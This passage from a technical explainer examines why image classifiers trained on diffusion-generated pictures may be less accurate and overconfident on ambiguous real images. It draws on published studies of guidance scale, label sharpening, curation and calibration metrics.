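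They then tried much more detailed prompts, in which the class name was followed by a language model's two- or three-sentence description of a training photograph. Coverage rose markedly, most of all for the generators that had done worst with bare class names, and accuracy on photographs improved. The effect on density is unclear. According to the results section, captions lowered it, but according to the discussion, they improved both coverage and density. The researchers plot the values without listing them.

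Captions written from real photographs are a best case, because a developer who has the photographs has less need of generated ones. Much of the variety in the generated pictures seems to come from the captions. When the researchers used only 100 captions per class and made five pictures from each, performance fell more for the generators that had gained most from captions than for those that did well with class names. One likely reason is that the first group makes much the same picture each time it gets the same prompt.

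Neither score is very reliable for rare images. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows, and *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) describes a case where unusual real images inflate it. An isolated photograph has a large sphere because its neighbours are far away, so the van in the fog could count as covered even when the nearest generated picture looks little like it. Coverage also doesn't measure how often each kind of image is generated. The second generator in the example would still have a coverage of 1.0 if it made 10,000 pictures and only four were unusual.

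### Transfer in both directions

When the generated pictures were made from class-name prompts, a classifier trained on photographs recognised them much better than a classifier trained on them recognised photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that this difference grew with newer generators and that detailed captions partly reduced it.

In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) used an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to make three versions of the full 1,000-class ImageNet, with 1,200 training pictures per class. For the first, they used dictionary-style class descriptions as prompts at a guidance scale of 7.5, after rewording 105 that had produced the wrong subject ("drake" gave a performer named Drake instead of a duck). The second used the same prompts at a scale of 2.5. In the third, every picture had its own prompt, built from random modifiers such as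 "uncommon", "overexposed" and "partially occluded". They measured spread as the average squared distance between a picture and the centre of its class in CLIP's feature space.

| Image set | Spread, as a share of ImageNet's | Trained and tested on this set (%) | Trained on this set, tested on ImageNet (%) | Trained on ImageNet, tested on this set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance 7.5 | 41% | 98.8 | 26.3 | 72.2 |
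| Guidance 2.5 | 69% | 91.0 | 43.4 | 59.2 |
| A new prompt for every picture | 84% | 81.2 | 45.3 | 50.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 100% | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

As spread increased, the generated classes became harder to separate, and the difference between the two directions of transfer shrank from 46 points to under 6. This supports the idea that narrowness made the classes too easy to separate. But the third set was about as hard to classify as ImageNet, and a model trained on it still reached only 45.3% accuracy on photographs, so easy separation can't explain most of the remaining gap for that set.

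A generated picture can be hard to classify because it doesn't correctly show what the prompt asked for. Marwood and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew mostly incoherent objects for "hammer", and screws, nuts and bolts for "nail". For "quail", it largely ignored the modifiers in the prompt and kept drawing the same standard bird. Adding "partially occluded" to a prompt therefore may not produce an occluded object, even if classifier accuracy drops.

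### Accuracy against guidance scale

Sariyildiz and colleagues found that strong guidance made images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 less useful for training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a classifier trained on images generated from bare class names at a guidance scale of 7.5 reached 43.1% accuracy on photographs. Lowering the scale to 2.0 raised accuracy to 63.5%, compared with 87.4% for training on photographs. On all 1,000 classes, with class descriptions as prompts, the same change raised accuracy from 26.2% to 42.9%.

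The choice of prompt also mattered less at the lower guidance scale. At 7.5, results for the four prompt styles ranged from 43.1% to 51.5%, and the best style placed the object in a random scene, such as a kitchen or a forest. At 2.0, all four fell between 63.1% and 64.8%. Lower guidance apparently supplied much of the variety that the richer prompts had been adding.

Generating more pictures raised accuracy, but most of the gain came from the first tenfold increase. With class descriptions at a scale of 2.0, accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 64.8% to 72.4% with ten times as many pictures, stayed at 72.4% with twenty times as many, and reached 73.3% with fifty times as many. If a generator almost never produces a certain kind of scene, generating more pictures mostly adds ones similar to those already in the set.

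In *Supplementary Material for Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues tested scales from 0 to 10 and found that values from 1 to 3 all worked well. They also compared a standard set of image distortions during training with a stronger set that adds many small crops of each picture. The stronger set raised accuracy by 0.8 points for photographs and 14.6 points for generated pictures. They think this suggests that strong distortions help a model transfer from one kind of image to another. The small crops may also have helped by showing parts of objects, which the photographs already included but the centred generated pictures mostly did not.

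Lowering guidance eventually stops helping. Marwood and colleagues found that pictures made at a scale of 1.0 were largely incoherent and gave substantially lower accuracy than those made at 2.5. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used three generators to build 54 versions of ImageNet, each with 1.3 million pictures. They measured each version's *recognisability*, meaning how well an existing ImageNet classifier identified the intended class, and its *diversity*, meaning how widely the pictures of a class were scattered in that classifier's feature space. Raising the guidance scale increased recognisability and reduced diversity, while the performance of models trained on the pictures, tested on photographs, first improved and then declined. The best scale for Stable Diffusion was 2.0.

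Fan and colleagues' analysis of individual classes suggests that narrowness isn't the main problem. With the best Stable Diffusion settings, classes with more recognisable images gained more from extra training data, but a class's diversity had almost no relation to its gain. They attribute most of the shortfall on ImageNet to concepts that the generators can't draw correctly. They add that diversity is a noisy measure for a single class, which could hide a real relationship. The comparison also held guidance and prompt style fixed, so it covers only the remaining differences in diversity among classes. Those may be small compared with the difference in diversity between a guidance scale of 2.0 and one of 7.5.

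A generated set can also be broader than ImageNet in some ways. Fan and colleagues found that classifiers trained on enough generated images sometimes outperformed those trained on photographs when tested on sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. ImageNet has few cartoons and paintings, but generators produce them readily. How narrow a generated set is therefore depends on which real images it is compared with.

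All these guidance results date from 2022 and 2023, and developers have since replaced the generators involved. The results are out of date as a measure of what image generators can do, but less so as evidence about training data, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 came first in the 2026 comparison with class-name prompts. However, a guidance scale of 2.0 may not be right for newer generators. Fan and colleagues found a different useful range for each of the three generators they tested, while Adamkiewicz and colleagues used 2.0 for all thirteen of theirs, so some of the newer ones may have scored below their best.

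### Concentration around typical images

Most of these comparisons involve generators trained on web pictures and tested on ImageNet, so a difference in content is mixed up with a loss of variety. *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (Yamaguchi and Fukuda, 2023) avoids this by using a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, the same small photographs that its output was meant to replace.

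They added noise to real photographs for a chosen number of steps, then had the model remove it. With few steps, the result stays close to the original photograph, while with all 100 it is fully generated. They then trained a classifier on the results and tested it on real photographs.

| Steps of noise added and removed | Accuracy on real photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (real photographs) | 89.52 |
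| 30 | 88.84 |
| 50 | 87.41 |
| 70 | 85.76 |
| 100 (fully generated) | 84.15 |

To find out what had changed, they passed the pictures through a classifier trained on real photographs and measured the entropy of its output, which is low when the classifier puts nearly all the probability on one class. Entropy fell as the number of steps rose, so the classifier was more certain about pictures that the model had redrawn more. This measurement comes closest in this section to measuring ambiguity, though a classifier's certainty can be misplaced. When Yamaguchi and Fukuda plotted the classifier's features in two dimensions, the generated pictures gathered around the *modes*, the places where real images of a class are most common, and covered the outer edge poorly.

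Their description of the sampler has no guidance term, so guidance probably didn't cause the concentration. They suggest that every denoising step moves an image towards more probable ones. But a basic diffusion model has this bias only if its estimates are wrong or its steps are too coarse, so one of those faults is the more likely cause.

The loss of 5.4 points is also small compared with the gaps for text-to-image generators. In *Analyzing Diffusion Models on Synthesizing Training Datasets*, a later version of the work, Yamaguchi (2025) again found that generated images cluster at the modes, but that adding them to real photographs significantly improved accuracy. A narrow generated set can therefore be useful when real photographs supply the less typical examples.

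### Texture and fine detail

Classifiers trained on generated images could be less accurate on photographs because of differences in fine texture rather than less variety in the training set. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested this with one classifier that used depth maps, which keep shapes and layout but discard colour and texture, and another that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show anything except texture. The gap between training on generated and on real images was smaller with depth maps than with ordinary images, and larger with patches. Detailed captions improved the depth-map results but barely changed the patch results. The gap was also larger when the images were filtered to keep only fine detail than when they were filtered to keep only coarse detail.

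Some of the damage comes from compression. Many generators use a network called a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) to shrink each picture to a compact code. The diffusion model works on the code, and the VAE turns the result back into pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the VAEs of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux, trained classifiers on the reconstructions, and tested them on untouched photographs. Accuracy fell from 51.6% to between 37.1% and 37.7% when the classifiers saw only fine detail, but only from 73.0% to between 69.7% and 70.6% when they saw the whole image.

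Because the reconstructed photographs show the same scenes as the originals, the test measures damage to detail separately from any loss of variety. Compression alone caused a drop of about 2 to 3 points, whereas replacing the photographs with generated pictures caused a drop of 27.5 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 53.7 for Flux-dev. Compression is therefore a minor part of the problem. The test doesn't cover poor textures that the diffusion model itself can produce.

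No experiment here cleanly separates narrowness from texture damage. The depth-map test removes useful information along with bad texture, and the coverage score could fall for either reason, because an otherwise faithful picture of a half-hidden van might land outside the real van's sphere if its texture is strange. The two problems also overlap, since a generator that paints every wall with the same smooth surface damages texture and reduces variety. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a classifier trained to tell real photographs from fully generated ones was right only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, compared with 90% for an older type of generator. Training on the generated images still lowered accuracy, so narrowness probably did more of the harm there. A better test would reverse the VAE one by training on only the most typical real photographs of each class, which would reduce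 variety and leave texture intact.

### How many generated pictures are ambiguous?

A classifier's accuracy on a generator's pictures sets a rough upper limit on the share that are ambiguous. If some pictures are so ambiguous that the most likely label is right only 60% of the time, even the best possible classifier would get 40% of them wrong. The actual classifier got 2.1% of all Qwen-Image pictures wrong, so at most about 5% of them can be that ambiguous. The limit is about 2% for SDXL-Turbo, 51% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 68% for photographs. The limit for photographs is too loose to show whether they contain more ambiguous images than generated sets do.

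The limit also depends on labels that come from the prompts. If a generator draws a dark shape behind a van only when the prompt is "cyclist", that shape is always labeled "cyclist" and counts as unambiguous, even though people would be unsure what it is.

Narrowness doesn't show whether a generated set lacks ambiguous images either. If a generator produced 500 near-identical pictures of a van with one curtained window for the prompt "camper", coverage would be very low, but every picture would be ambiguous. The studies above measure accuracy, spread and, in one case, a classifier's certainty. Counting the ambiguous images would require several people to label the same samples of generated pictures and photographs, which none of the studies reports doing.

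## Why would missing ambiguous images make a classifier too sure of itself?

A generated training set with far fewer ambiguous images than real scenes would have could make a classifier overconfident in three ways, though it won't necessarily do so. Guidance may leave some ambiguous images in the set but change how many come from each class, so the classifier learns probabilities that are too extreme (*sharpening*). The set may have no images in some region of input space, so the data don't determine the network's confidence there (*extrapolation*). Or the set may include an ambiguous image with a hard label copied from the prompt (*single labels*). All three could affect the same classifier, but they need different corrections.

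### Sharpening

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If 60 of every 100 similar images are labelled "cyclist", the average loss on them is lowest when the model gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.6. The classifier with the lowest possible loss therefore reproduces the label shares among similar images in its training set.

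Guidance harms such a classifier because it removes a larger share of the less likely classes than of the likely ones. Making ambiguous images rarer would do no harm by itself. If a developer deleted nine in ten dusk scenes regardless of what they showed, the split between cyclists, pedestrians and parked bicycles would stay at 60:30:10.

In the idealised formula, pictures generated for class c follow p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ / Z_c, where Z_c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The figures below are calculated from this formula, not measured in an experiment. If Z_c is the same for every class and the developer generates equally many pictures of each, then at w = 2 the three prompts produce scenes of the van at dusk in the ratio 0.6² to 0.3² to 0.1², or 36 to 9 to 1. Since 36 of every 46 such scenes are labelled as cyclists, the classifier learns a cyclist probability of 0.78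 instead of 0.6. It learns 0.97 at w = 5 and 0.99 at w = 7.5.

In general,

learned probability of c = p(c | x)ʷ / Σ p(c′ | x)ʷ

where the sum runs over all the classes. The odds between two classes are the ratio of their probabilities, and this formula raises them to the power w. In logarithms, it multiplies every log-odds by w. With only two classes, a true probability of 0.60 means odds of 1.5 to 1. At w = 2 the odds become 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69, and at w = 7.5 they become about 21 to 1, or 0.95.

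Images on the boundary between two classes also become rarer relative to clear ones. Their relative frequency is multiplied by 2^(1−w), so they are half as common at w = 2, an eighth as common at w = 4, and about a ninetieth as common at w = 7.5.

To show the effect across a whole dataset, consider the two overlapping Gaussian clouds that Chidambaram and colleagues analysed, centred at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. About 24% of real inputs in this example lie within 0.5 of the boundary, where the more likely class never has a true probability above 0.73. The best classifier trained on idealised guided samples would behave as follows on real inputs.

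| Guidance scale w | Training samples within 0.5 of the boundary | Average confidence on real inputs there | Accuracy there | Average confidence on all real inputs | Accuracy on all real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.62 | 62% | 0.84 | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 0.72 | 62% | 0.92 | 84% |
| 4 | 7% | 0.83 | 62% | 0.96 | 84% |
| 7.5 | 2% | 0.91 | 62% | 0.98 | 84% |

Multiplying the log-odds by w doesn't change which class is more likely, so accuracy stays the same, and measuring it can't detect pure sharpening, however severe. At w = 7.5, confidence exceeds accuracy by 14 points overall but by 29 points near the boundary, so the overall average understates overconfidence on ambiguous images, where it matters most.

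Generating more pictures at the same guidance scale doesn't help either. A larger set only brings the classifier closer to the sharpened probabilities.

The boundary between classes c and c′ moves if their constants Z_c and Z_c′ differ. Z_c is smaller for a class that overlaps heavily with others, because guidance removes more of its images. A developer who generates equal numbers of images for each class then replaces the removed images with more of the kind that remain. The boundary shifts to the point where the true log-odds of c against c′ equal log(Z_c / Z_c′) / w. For example, if campers had half the Z of vans at w = 2, the boundary would run through images that are campers 41% of the time, and the classifier would call slightly too many vehicles campers.

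*Temperature scaling*, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one number before the softmax, can correct pure sharpening. Dividing by w restores the true log-odds exactly if the Z_c are equal, and otherwise leaves only the boundary shift. Researchers could test this calculation by training classifiers on sets from one generator at several guidance scales, then plotting each classifier's log-odds on real images against the log-odds of people's votes. The slope should rise in proportion to w.

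### How real guidance changes the calculation

Guided samplers don't draw from the idealised distribution that the formula describes. In a one-dimensional example from Bradley and Nakkiran, a class has a variance of 1 before guidance. At w = 7.5 the formula gives a variance of 0.24, but the standard sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step, gives 0.14, and the deterministic sampler gives 0.011. If other classes narrowed in the same way and their centres came no closer together, the class probabilities would change even more abruptly between them than the formula implies.

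The model that Pfrommer and colleagues solved exactly gives more support to the formula, at least in its simplest case. If each class is a single cluster and the captionless network's distribution is one cloud of the same width, the deterministic sampler keeps the cluster's width and moves it to w times its distance from the overall average. For two classes equally far from that average, a short calculation shows that the log-odds between the guided clusters are exactly w times the true ones. This is the same sharpening as before, although the samples are in quite different places.

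A real network learns from a finite set of samples, so it matters where they fall. With centres at +1 and −1 and w = 4, this model moves the clusters to +4 and −4. Only about 0.02% of the training samples would then fall within 0.5 of the boundary, compared with 7% under the idealised formula. An ideal classifier could still work out the probabilities near the boundary from the shape of the two clusters, but a network isn't given that shape in advance and has almost no examples from the region, so its confidence there depends on how it extrapolates.

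### Extrapolation

If a classifier already labels every training image correctly, it can reduce its loss further by scaling up all its raw scores. Suppose images lie on a line, with the boundary between two classes at 0 and every training image at least 1 away from it. Suppose also that the classifier's confidence in the right-hand class at position x is 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), where k sets how steeply confidence rises.

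| Steepness k | Confidence at x = 1, the nearest training image | Confidence at x = 0.2, where there are no training images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.98 |

Every increase in k lowers the loss on every training image, so training keeps pushing k up, and confidence in the gap rises as a side effect. Ambiguous images would stop this. If the training set contained images at 0.2, with 60% from the right-hand class and 40% from the left, their average loss would be 0.67 at k = 2 but 1.62 at k = 20. In practice, k stops growing because developers eventually stop training and usually add *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, but neither ensures that k stops at the right value for images the network has never seen.

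A related result concerns inputs that lie beyond the training data rather than between its classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions of the input. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually stays within one region. From there on, the gap between one class's score and the others grows steadily, and softmax turns that gap into a confidence that approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same linear function in any region, a condition that ordinary training would hardly ever violate.

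Hein and colleagues then multiplied images of random noise by a growing constant until each network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the scaled inputs are no longer valid images, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to photographs. But when they forced the pixels back into the valid range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

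Natural pictures of unfamiliar things produced a milder version of the same fault. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of its ten classes, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.74 on photographs of classrooms. It had seen neither house numbers nor classrooms in training, so its confidence should have fallen much further on them. A network that spread its probability evenly across the ten classes would have had a confidence of 0.1.

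Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, which made up half of each training batch. The CIFAR-10 network learned to give noise the minimum confidence of 0.10, and its confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.33. But its confidence stayed at 0.74 on classrooms and at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs from other classes. Low confidence learned on noise didn't carry over to pictures that resembled the training photographs. A half-hidden cyclist looks much more like a cyclist than like noise, so a detector would probably need examples of half-hidden cyclists, or something close to them, to learn the right confidence.

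Temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a fixed number, can't correct how the network extrapolates. A divisor large enough to bring confidence down to 0.6 in the gap between classes would also lower it on clear images, where high confidence was right. For inputs far outside the training data, any fixed divisor only means that the network becomes nearly certain further out. Hein and colleagues conclude that for ReLU networks only a change to the architecture can remove this overconfidence far from the data. Radial basis function networks, which base their scores on distance from the training examples, provably approach equal probabilities for all classes as that distance grows. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to an ordinary network also rules out arbitrarily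 high confidence, because far from the data probability shifts from the original classes to the extra one.

These theorems give only partial support to the claim about generated images. An ambiguous picture often lies between two classes, where a classifier's confidence must pass through low values as its answer changes. Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't determine how wide this low-confidence region is. It also doesn't cover transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. The ResNet-50 that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained on generated pictures is a ReLU network, but most of the newer designs that Minderer and colleagues found to be well calibrated are not.

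Unlike sharpening, extrapolation can also reduce accuracy, because the boundary may fall anywhere in the gap. The classifier might label a camper van as a van with 0.95 confidence, even though people would call it a camper six times in ten.

### Single labels

Hard labels make a classifier overconfident when ambiguous pictures appear under only one prompt, or when they are so few that the network memorises each one with its label. If the generator instead drew scenes like the van at dusk for "cyclist", "pedestrian" and "parked bicycle" in a 60:30:10 ratio, the labels would average out and a well-fitted classifier would learn to give "cyclist" a probability of 0.6.

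de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, measured how quickly the averaging works in a simulation. They drew between 4 and 10,000 points from two overlapping clouds and estimated the centre of each cloud twice, once from hard labels and once from soft labels that gave each point's exact class probabilities. The soft labels gave more accurate estimates, especially in small samples, but the advantage shrank towards zero as the sample grew. As they explain, a point with a soft label of 75% and 25% carries the same information as four points in the same place, three with one hard label and one with the other.

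The simulated point clouds had only two dimensions, so new points soon landed near old ones. Photographs vary in far more ways, so even a large set may contain few scenes that closely resemble the van at dusk. Hard labels are therefore probably more harmful for images than in the simulation, although a network that treats a range of half-hidden shapes as similar can average their labels.

*Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2021) shows how changing the labels can affect a classifier when the inputs stay the same. The study classified car radar readings of seven kinds of object, including cars, bicycles, pedestrians and stop signs. Distant objects reflect little power, so a stop sign 35 metres away appears as a single small peak near the noise. That peak could easily come from something else, but its hard label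 is just as certain as that of a stop sign at close range.

They compared hard labels with *label smoothing*, which takes a small share of the probability from the labelled class and spreads it over all the classes. One version took the same 10% from every example, another took more from distant objects, and a third took more from objects with a weak reflection. The first of two test sets came from a driving scene not used in training.

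| Training labels | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Average confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 52.5 | 0.227 | 0.67 |
| Smoothed by 10% | 53.1 | 0.108 | 0.55 |
| Smoothed by distance | 53.2 | 0.048 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed by reflected power | 53.5 | 0.036 | 0.45 |

The networks were about equally accurate, so the labels mainly affected confidence. The two versions that adjusted for each object's difficulty did better than uniform smoothing, which suggests that it helps to soften labels more for ambiguous objects. But the experiment doesn't show that hard labels alone caused the original overconfidence. Accuracy was near 50% in an unfamiliar scene, so much of the overconfidence probably came from the change of scene, and almost any method that lowered confidence would have improved the ECE.

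### Curated photographs

Standard photo datasets also lack many ambiguous images because their creators excluded them. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) reports that CIFAR-10's creators told labellers that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one, and that ImageNet's creators accepted an image only if several online workers agreed.

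Aitchison models this as a rule that S people label each image independently and the image enters the collection only if they all agree. Someone who gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.6 agrees with two others on "cyclist" with a probability of 0.6³. Among the accepted images, the probability of class y is therefore

p(y | x)^S / Σ p(y′ | x)^S

which is the sharpening formula with S in place of w. Three people who must all agree sharpen a photograph collection as much as idealised guidance at w = 3 sharpens a generated one. If a developer trained a generator on such a collection and ran it at w = 2, the two effects would multiply, and the log-odds would come out six times too large.

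There is some evidence that real curation is strict. About 50 people later relabelled the CIFAR-10 test set, and they all agreed on almost half of the images. Aitchison takes this to mean that S could be larger than 10, a stronger effect than Stable Diffusion's default guidance has. But he adds that nobody can calculate S without knowing what the rejected images looked like. Most of the collected images could also have been clear before filtering, in which case high agreement would be weak evidence of a strict filter.

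Aitchison developed the model to explain a puzzle about *Bayesian neural networks*, which average the predictions of many possible networks, each weighted by how well it explains the data. These averages often improve when researchers sharpen the weighting, which is called using a *cold posterior*, although in theory they should get worse. If a collection includes only images whose labelers agreed, each label is stronger evidence than one person's opinion, and sharpening accounts for that.

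He tested this on pictures of galaxies, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One dataset had 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other had the 12,500 that the volunteers agreed on most. Sharpening changed the test error by a factor of about three on the agreed galaxies, but by only about 20% on the random ones.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, got less favourable results. Without data augmentation, sharpening didn't help on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, although people had curated both. They then imitated curation by keeping only the images that all copies of a trained network labelled the same way. Sharpening still didn't help when they filtered only the training images, but it did when they also filtered the test images. They conclude that curation is one of several causes of the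 cold-posterior effect.

The second experiment fits the argument about ambiguous images. Probabilities that are too sharp for images in general can be right for a test set that leaves out the hard cases. Aitchison makes the same distinction in theory, recommending the sharpened formula for curated test images and the original probabilities for images "from the wild". A car's camera takes uncurated images, so a detector trained on strictly curated photographs would also be somewhat overconfident.

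Generated and real training sets therefore differ in degree, and the size of the difference is uncertain. At w = 2, the guidance scale used in several studies in the previous section, idealised guidance sharpens no more than requiring two people to agree on the label would. Unvetted web photographs should show much less sharpening, and they are the fairest comparison for the claim because generators learn from them.

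### Standard training methods that lower confidence

Developers usually alter the images or labels they train a classifier on, and label smoothing is the countermeasure whose effect is easiest to calculate. Suppose there are two classes, and a sharpened training set would teach a confidence of 0.95 on an ambiguous image where the true probability is 0.60. If the developer replaces 10% of every label with an even split, the best possible classifier learns 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 0.91. On an image that is certainly a cyclist, it learns 0.95 instead of 1. The classifier is still far too confident on the ambiguous image and is now slightly underconfident on the clear one. Smoothing may improve the ECE if most predictions were overconfident, but it barely changes the confidence on ambiguous images.

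*Mixup* blends two training images, for instance 60% of a cyclist with 40% of a pedestrian, and blends their labels in the same proportion. This puts examples with intermediate labels between the classes, which should limit both the growth of the raw scores and the effect of single labels. But the blended picture looks like a double exposure, and the results of Hein and colleagues suggest that lower confidence learned on one kind of strange image may not carry over to real occlusion.

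Cropping and erasing parts of a picture come closer to real difficulty. A crop that keeps only the top of a rider's helmet and one wheel resembles a half-hidden cyclist, and a crop from a picture of a pedestrian with a bicycle may look much the same. Because the two crops keep different labels, the network has to divide its probability between the classes. The split depends on how the developer crops the pictures and how many there are of each class, so it may not match the 0.6 of the real scene, but the network's confidence would probably be lower than without the crops.

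Mistakes by the generator also lower the classifier's confidence. If one in ten pictures for each of two prompts shows the other class, the best possible classifier never learns a confidence above 0.9 for either. Stable Diffusion 2.1 probably made many such mistakes and Qwen-Image few, so they lowered the Qwen-Image classifier's confidence less. A generator that follows prompts better could therefore make overconfidence worse, even if it produces just as many ambiguous pictures.

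## How can confidence on ambiguous images be checked?

A classifier can have a near-perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and still be badly overconfident on every ambiguous image. To compute the ECE, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the bins. N is the total number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence.

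A low expected calibration error (ECE) over a whole test set can hide overconfidence on ambiguous images. Suppose 95% of the test images are clear, and a classifier has a confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.99 on them. The other 5% are ambiguous, and on these its confidence is 0.96 and its accuracy is 0.60. If ECE is computed with 15 equal-width bins, every prediction falls in the top bin, which runs from 0.933 to 1. Average confidence in that bin is 0.9695 and accuracy is 0.9705, so the ECE is only 0.001. The classifier is overconfident by 36 points on the ambiguous images, but this is nearly canceled by its 2-point underconfidence on the clear images, which are 19 times as numerous.

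Narrower bins would help only if the classifier happened to give clear and ambiguous images different confidences. A hundred bins would separate 0.96 from 0.97 and raise the ECE to 0.037, but no choice of bins could separate the two groups if both had a confidence of 0.97. Bins sort images by the model's own confidence, which barely differs between clear and ambiguous images when the model has this fault. Researchers therefore need to sort images in a way that doesn't depend on the model.

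Checking confidence on ambiguous images requires labels that reflect what individual people answered. Most benchmarks record one label per image, often the majority's choice. If 60% of people see a cat in a blurred photograph and 40% see a dog, the benchmark label is "cat", and a classifier that answers "cat" with 0.96 confidence is counted as right every time. Across many such images, it would look slightly underconfident. Measured against individual people's answers, its accuracy would be 0.60, far below its confidence.

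### Many labels for each image

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built the CIFAR-10H dataset by collecting individual people's answers for all 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. They recruited 2,571 people online, and each sorted 200 images into the ten classes. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped 14 people who failed too many. The rest gave 511,400 answers, about 51 per image.

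The photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, which suited the purpose because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of distinct objects. Even so, people were nearly unanimous about most of the images, and about 30% of the images account for most of the uncertainty.

Measuring how ambiguous a single image is requires labels from many people. If 60% of all people would label an image "cat" and the rest "dog", the percentage in a sample of 51 people would typically be off by about 7 points, and in a sample of six by about 20. Three people would all give the same label 28% of the time, making the image look clear.

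In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) used the votes to score each image. The score is one minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share for any other label. It is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label ties with it, and close to 2 if nearly everyone chose the same other label. Images that leading classifiers got wrong had much higher scores than randomly chosen images. The score also separates disputed images from mislabelled ones. The entropy of the votes would miss the mislabelled ones, because a dog mislabelled as a cat gets unanimous votes for "dog" and so an entropy of zero.

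Peterson and colleagues also trained eight kinds of convolutional network on the CIFAR-10H images, once with the official hard labels and once with each image's vote shares as a soft label. The soft labels raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 photographs from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a harder set, with gazelles standing in for deer and zebras for horses, they raised it from 49.4% to 51.4%. Confidence changed more than accuracy did. Networks trained on the votes were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

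In a further experiment, they took networks already trained on the 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 training images and continued training them on CIFAR-10H images with various kinds of label. They then computed the cross-entropy between each network's probabilities and people's votes on images left out of training, where lower is better. These are the results for VGG, one of the eight network designs.

| Labels in the additional training | Cross-entropy against people's votes |
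|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 0.54 |
| Official labels with mixup (blended pairs of images) | 0.47 |
| Average votes for the image's class | 0.42 |
| Votes for the image itself | 0.34 |
| One hard label drawn from the image's votes, redrawn on every pass | 0.35 |

A network trained on class averages can learn that cats and dogs are easy to confuse. The votes for each image also show which cats look like dogs, and using them lowered the cross-entropy further. Hard labels did no harm when they varied in the same proportions as people's answers (last row), which fits the earlier account of single labels. But every row uses the same images, so the experiment shows how labels affect confidence, not how leaving out ambiguous images affects it. The most accurate of the eight designs was not among the three whose probabilities came closest to the votes, so accuracy was a poor guide to agreement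 with people.

### Overconfidence from majority votes

Training on majority votes makes a classifier overconfident on ambiguous images, and adding voters increases the overconfidence. If 60% of people would call a certain kind of scene "cyclist" and 40% "pedestrian", the majority of three people will choose "cyclist" 65% of the time, and the majority of 51 people about 93% of the time. A classifier fitted to many such scenes with majority labels from 51 people would therefore learn a probability of about 0.93 for "cyclist" instead of 0.6.

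*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes a simple model in which people label images independently and their answers follow a logistic curve. A classifier fitted to every individual answer recovers the right probabilities. One fitted to majority votes learns log-odds that are too large, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters. When the assumed curve is wrong, however, adding voters still helps the majority-vote classifier find the right boundary, but stops helping the classifier fitted to every answer.

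Most photograph benchmarks have labels of this kind, which is another reason to expect some overconfidence from a classifier trained on photographs.

Developers often correct a trained model's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by a number called the temperature. They choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on held-out images, which usually have majority labels too. When the model's answer matches the majority label, the loss always falls as confidence rises, even if 40% of people disagreed with that label. Only images that the model gets wrong raise the chosen temperature. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this temperature is too low whenever the model's confidence on ambiguous images exceeds the share of people who agree with it.

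Calibrating a model to majority labels can worsen its calibration to individual answers, as in an example with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, 70% of labels would be class 1 and 30% class 2, but the majority label is always class 1. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against individual answers from 6.26% to 9.64%. The chosen temperature was 0.62, and dividing the logits by a number below 1 raises confidence.

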